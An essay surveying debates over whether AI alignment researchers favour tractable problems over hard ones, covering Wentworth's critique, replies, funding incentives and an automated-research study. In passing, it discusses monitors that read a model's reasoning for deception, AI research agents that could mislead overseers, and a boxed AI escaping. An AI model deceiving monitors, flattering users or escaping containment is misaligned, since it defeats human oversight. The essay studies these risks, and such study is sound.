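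Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but he complained that in alignment the most popular work is bad, so newcomers copy the wrong things. Gao replied that the same was true of capabilities research for a long time. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the paper that measured how models improve with size went almost unnoticed when it came out.

Gao makes the stronger historical argument, but his comparison overlooks a difference between capabilities and alignment. A neglected idea about capabilities can eventually win acceptance because anyone can see that the resulting model works better. If alignment failures can go unnoticed, as in the vault example, people may never find out that a neglected idea about alignment works.

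Wentworth also offered a test for partial results in a February 2025 essay, *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress*. A partial result counts only if it will stay useful no matter how someone solves the central problems, because the solution will change many other things in ways nobody can predict. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception work only as long as the model reasons in writing and the writing reflects what it is doing. If the eventual solution relies on an AI that doesn't write out its reasoning, the monitors will have contributed nothing to it.

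Taken literally, the test is too strict. A result that would help with three out of ten possible solutions is still worth something, and may be a better bet than a tiny chance at one that would help with all ten. The test is also hard to apply in advance. Gao recalled that when GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns, nobody could tell whether this was a first step toward general intelligence or a passing amusement. He thinks interpretability is in the same position now.

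A reviewer who found much of *The Field of AI Alignment* insightful went further than Gao and questioned whether researchers should work backwards from a given problem at all. The reviewer thinks that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should aim at deep scientific understanding. TsviBT grants that enough easy steps would eventually reach the hard problems, but doubts that they would do so in time. The two sides may therefore agree about which problems matter and disagree about whether easier work will reach them soon enough.

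### Leaving the hard part to AI

Some researchers hope to avoid this choice by making present-day AI safe enough to do the hard research. AI can already do part of the easy research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in other models. The faults included deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about half an hour and shared the results.

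The agents' score on each test was the share of the gap their method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

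For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea, these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

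Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score on every test without harming the model's general abilities. But even a much closer result would have weakened the case for people spending their careers on this sort of work.

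Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they are easy to measure, so the result is weak evidence about the hard problems. They contrast the faults with ELK and with the general problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets their errors pass. A research paper can then mislead people in the same way as the camera's picture in the vault example. Using an AI to solve ELK requires a way to tell a real solution from a convincing false one, which is close to the problem ELK poses.

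The circularity is only partial. AI could do much of the mathematics in agent foundations without anyone having to trust it, because a computer can check a proof whoever wrote it. People would still have to judge whether a theorem about an idealised agent applies to the AI they have built. Debate might help them judge this, which is another reason to doubt that work on debate misses the problems that matter.

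Even the easy part depends on good measures, and here alignment research faces a separate criticism, closer to Freedman's than to Kaplan's. A safety questionnaire records what a model says it would do, which may differ from what it does when it has the chance. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this by also testing the trained models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models behaved better than before in almost every comparison. But when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

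### Interpretability changes course

Wentworth is less critical of interpretability than of other alignment research. He thinks most interpretability work is bad too, often because of streetlighting, but that it is much closer to what a healthy field of alignment would look like. He told Gao that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times more time than it seems to have.

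Some of its practitioners have since moved away from the most ambitious version of the project. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from a popular method of splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable parts, and gave the method lower priority. Arb Research describes a "pragmatic" branch of the field that uses simpler tools on concrete safety problems without waiting for a complete explanation of the model. Its supporters hope to quickly produce useful ways to monitor and control models, and to measure whether they work. Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 people work in this branch, well below its figure for reverse engineering.

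The pragmatists have set aside a hard problem for others on which they expect quick progress, which looks like searching under the streetlight. But if Wentworth is right that the full project needs ten times more time than there is, they would probably finish too late if they stayed with it. Their work may also be relevant to ELK. One of their simple tools is the probe, which they use to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a particular idea. A good enough probe might reveal that the vault is empty while the camera still shows the treasure.

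Researchers can test a probe when they know what the model knows, for instance because they put the knowledge there. Such tests don't show whether the probe would stay accurate on a more capable model whose knowledge nobody can check, which is the question Wentworth says the field avoids.

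## Why researchers would favour easy problems, and the proposed remedies

Wentworth has two explanations of how a field full of capable people could end up working on easy problems. In the first, nobody picks a problem because it is easy, but the people who happen to have easy problems are the ones who stay. In the second, which is the only one that is strictly a drunkard's search, researchers look at a hard problem, see no way to approach it, and turn to something else without admitting it to themselves.

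### The people who stay

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth illustrates the first explanation with two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see his results but can hardly measure whether those results make anyone safer.

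Selection of this kind can be very strong, even if nobody prefers easy work. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and funders review them once a year. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have results, and the rest leave. After three reviews, about one person remains on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones.

Selection can fill a field with easy work whether or not that work matters, so the amount of easy work is no reason to think it useless. For this reason, Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

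The model also undercuts the third premise, that researchers chose their problems for being easy. Bob chose debate because it excited him. Alice had a good reason to leave, because someone with no idea how to proceed has almost no chance of finding anything. Like the players who settled for a ruby, researchers may search badly as a group even if none of them makes a mistake.

Some people who replied to Wentworth said the story matched their own experience. One had repeatedly spent months on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Another thought that almost all junior researchers chase papers for too long, and said they would have stopped sooner themselves if they hadn't needed to show visible progress to get short grants. A few volunteered accounts can show that the mechanism is real, but not how much of the field's work it explains.

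Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, offered a different reason why so few people do theory. She argued that after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. MIRI's pessimism also encouraged people to reason that if MIRI was right, nothing would help, so they might as well assume it was wrong. On this account, people avoided the hard problems because experts had told them the work was hopeless, which isn't quite the same as preferring easy problems.

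### Companies and funders

Wentworth adds a special case in which a company selects the theory. Its head, whom he calls Sam, wants to win the race to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, whose theory implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose theory Sam can read, with some strain, as sometimes allowing it. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than Paul's own. The names allude to Yudkowsky, Christiano and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

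In this story, a theory wins because it permits what the company already wants to do, which has little to do with how easy the theory is to work on. The same things would also happen if Paul were right. But the motive is plausible, and even Kwa, one of Wentworth's harshest critics, agrees that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, gives funders a similar role in his history *What just happened?* (2026). He dates the turn towards pragmatic, experimental alignment research to around when OpenAI began and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, became active in the field. By Ngo's figures, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who worked on its grants, explained that agent foundations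 "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would not attract many new people.

Ngo concludes that the funder was following prestige. He also thinks academic prestige favours easy work, because pressure to publish rewards problems that fit into a single paper. The OpenAI grant is weaker evidence for his argument than its size suggests, since it also bought Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. But Dewey's explanation does show that a funder chose research partly because it appealed to people who, as Ngo complains, did not yet take the danger seriously.

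Ngo's own charge is more serious than wasted effort. He argues that the pragmatic turn helped speed up the development of more capable AI, and that no widely accepted definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is reliably good for the world. He wants new norms and ways to hold people accountable. If he is right, even sound results from Bob could do harm.

### Flinching away

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems. In his example, Carol starts on ELK and briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors. She sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

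Carol justifies her choice of an easier problem after making it. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that she only means to help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful. He considers the particular reason unimportant, since anyone argued out of one will quickly find another.

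The closest he comes to an experiment is a workshop in which people tried to plan the whole solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move. He had heard that participants very reliably made Carol's first excuse. This is decent evidence that people under pressure invent convenient assumptions, but weaker evidence about professional researchers, who have years to notice a bad assumption and colleagues who can point it out.

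Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety work of AI companies, asked whether flinching happens at all. In his experience, researchers win approval for finding new difficulties. He agreed that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable. But he said nearly all the alignment researchers he knew claimed to work on the main problem, and about 90% of them were doing work that looked good by that standard. He said things might be different in universities or at MATS. He also thought that if Wentworth were right, Wentworth should be able to convince these researchers that their projects were doomed, and he was fairly sure Wentworth couldn't.

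TsviBT replied that flinching certainly happens. He said that five years earlier, people had more or less admitted that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related to safety. This is the best direct testimony for the third premise, since these people sound like the drunk explaining himself to the policeman, but it doesn't fit Carol, who has hidden her reasons from herself.

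He also offered an explanation for why argument fails. Someone attached to the idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed computer may protect that plan by continuing to assume that no AI will be clever enough to get out. The same assumption then keeps them from seeing the flaws in their next plan, which is to release AIs gradually and recall any that misbehave. Wentworth, by contrast, found that the researchers he argues with usually concede the difficulty but insist that their work is valuable anyway, as part of a larger solution or a step towards it.

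Researchers who defend working on an easier problem are sometimes right, which is a weakness of the flinching model. Kwa objected that simplifying a problem and solving an easier version first are standard methods, which the mathematician George Pólya recommended in *How to Solve It*. A good researcher would therefore also give Carol's first two excuses, and a theory that counts every defence as a rationalization can't be used to distinguish that researcher from one who is flinching.

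A better test is what Carol does after solving the easier version. Pólya advised solving a related problem and then using it on the original one. A commenter on an older discussion of the streetlight effect imagined a researcher who wants to settle P versus NP, an open question in the theory of computation, but must first solve some problems in information theory. She enjoys them, wins a reputation for them and forgets about P versus NP. Each step would have looked reasonable at the time, so the drift would be visible in her record over several years but probably not in an argument with her in any one week.

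Some people stay with a problem even when they can't see how to make progress. Someone who teaches people how to think, and sometimes puts them in this position on purpose, reported that they go quiet and that this seems to be when they start doing real work.

Users of LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, also disagreed about the flinching model when they reviewed the posts of 2024 a year later. One reviewer found it insightful. Another dismissed the whole post as armchair psychology about opponents' mental defects. Kwa gave it minus four points and thought most of it amounted to someone who likes physics-style research "complaining about how the taste of the average alignment researcher differs from theirs".

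### Theorists under their own lamp

Critics can make the same accusation against theorists. In 2017 the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi used an award speech to compare his field to alchemy, because it relied on methods that nobody understood. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, answered with the joke about the keys. In his version, the people under the streetlight stick to methods they can prove things about and ignore others that work better. He blamed this attitude for leading most researchers to abandon neural networks for a decade or more.

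An account by Rif Saurous, a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, largely supports LeCun. LeCun would visit the lab with impressive results from neural networks, but whenever lab members tried to repeat his work, the networks failed to train. The members went back to methods that were easier to train and had a better theory, and they used each advantage to justify the other. But those methods also performed better than any others they had.

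LeCun added that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. But James Watt, who greatly improved the steam engine, drew on research into heat by his friend, the chemist Joseph Black.

Nate Showell makes the equivalent charge in alignment. He calls agent foundations a castle in the clouds, and thinks the field's biggest intellectual failure was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Kwa suggested that MIRI worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, partly because it could hire people to do it. One contributor to the early mathematics has said that agent foundations has little connection with the AIs now under development, and that he loves doing it. Even very hard mathematics can evidently be a streetlight, because a mathematician at least knows what would count as an answer.

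The defence is that neat problems have helped decision theory advance. Philosophers had long argued over puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty, in which a coin toss decides whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice. When woken, she remembers no earlier waking and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Wei Dai tried to answer many such puzzles with a single idea, which became updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best in advance, instead of choosing the best act given what it has since learned. In a 2013 discussion, a commenter sympathetic to MIRI argued that the puzzles had helped by giving Dai a list of questions to answer.

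Dai agreed that the list had helped, but doubted that most of the dozens of papers on Sleeping Beauty after the first few had. Similarly, under the rule for searching boxes, one look beneath the lamp may be worthwhile and a second a mistake. The defence also applies to Bob, since anyone who excuses toy problems in decision theory because they may lead to something deeper has to consider the same excuse for toy experiments on debate.

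### Recruiting physicists

The charge's fourth premise is that the bottleneck problems need different people in different surroundings. Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He believes that most newcomers to alignment have come from university effective altruism clubs, whose members are typical science undergraduates from typical universities. He thinks people need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc to see how to approach the hard problems, though not necessarily the degree, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people who lack this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

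Ryan Kidd replied with figures on MATS up to 2024 that don't match this picture. Only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, most applicants had come through personal recommendations, posts on X and introductory courses, in that order, and AI safety student groups ranked sixth. These figures make it hard to blame the state of the field on undergraduates, but they aren't a complete answer, because a professional who applies to MATS may have first met the subject in a student club years before. They also cover only one programme, and are little evidence of whether its participants have the skills Wentworth wants.

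The commenter aysja doubted that the missing ingredient was a physicist's kind of ability. She stressed judgement, originality and a willingness to stay confused for a long time, and noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to a theory. Wentworth answered that he had physicists in mind more for the number of mathematical tools they know than for their raw intelligence. He said people usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there.

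This makes Wentworth's best evidence less convincing. He reports that physicists who grasp the hard problems tend to see ways to start on them immediately, and mentions the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. But Kaplan's boy with the hammer also sees immediately what to do, and Bob also feels that he is making progress, though Wentworth thinks he is wrong. Wentworth would need results that bear on the hard problems to show that the physicists differ from Bob. One commenter asked what had come out of ILIAD half a year later.

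Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already tried selecting for raw ability when recruiting for the field in France, seeking out International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the country's most selective university. He found that the people who later succeeded were those who cared about the problem and had read about it. This suggests that introducing talented people to alignment isn't enough to keep them working on it. It isn't a direct test of Wentworth's proposal, though, because Segerie's recruits were younger and knew less than physics postdocs.

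Wentworth also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the current field, to encourage one another's work on the core problems. If selection is as strong as he says, this makes sense, because newcomers who joined the existing field would face the same pressures as Alice. But MIRI is a precedent, and Kosoy, who respects its work and once had its support, describes it as an echo chamber that paid too little attention to earlier research. Adam Shai, another researcher with doubts about the mainstream approach, warned fellow dissenters against settling into the role of outsiders who talk about interesting things but make no real progress. He thought they should demonstrate their ideas in an experiment or a model, if only to check that they weren't fooling themselves.

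A dispute over Ngo's account of this history raises the same worry. Ngo thinks funders should have given MIRI far more money. Dai replied that MIRI itself had planned for years to have a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, build a self-improving AI, so more money might have funded that. Ngo questioned whether this was still the plan by 2016, and added that it would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Even if Ngo is right, a group can foresee a danger and still plan poorly for it.

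### Paying for slow work

Kwa thinks harmful streetlighting comes mostly from incentives, so he would change those before looking for cleverer people. He proposes longer funding, pay for work that is slow to show results, and credit for plans that could scale to superintelligence. In the earlier example, longer funding could mean that funders reviewed the 200 researchers once in three years instead of every year. If the same shares had something to show, then even with exactly the same researchers, 20 would remain on the hard problems instead of about one, alongside 80 on the easy ones.

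Kidd partly agrees. A doctoral student in physics, similar to the recruit Wentworth has in mind, had asked how to start in alignment and could find no way in except MATS. TsviBT advised against it, arguing that the programme would use up the student's energy and hope, then add pressure to win a grant for more of the same work. Kidd defended the value of good mentors and of colleagues who criticise one's ideas, but accepted that participants shouldn't have to apply for competitive grants so early. He hoped to find money for some of them to explore for one or two years.

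Other commenters suggested publishing failures. When Alice gives up on ELK, nobody learns what she tried, while Bob's results attract imitators. If she wrote it up, the next person could start further along, and a funder would have something to judge besides Bob's papers. Publishing failures takes little effort and would help even if Wentworth is wrong about which problems matter.

Longer grants are riskier because a funder who waits three years for results will also spend three years paying researchers who are stuck. Giving credit for plans that might scale to superintelligence requires somebody to judge which ones might. One commenter proposed asking forecasters to predict how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years, and funding the work that scored well. That would suit funders who already trust MIRI's judgement, but others would still have to decide for themselves which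 problems are the hard ones.
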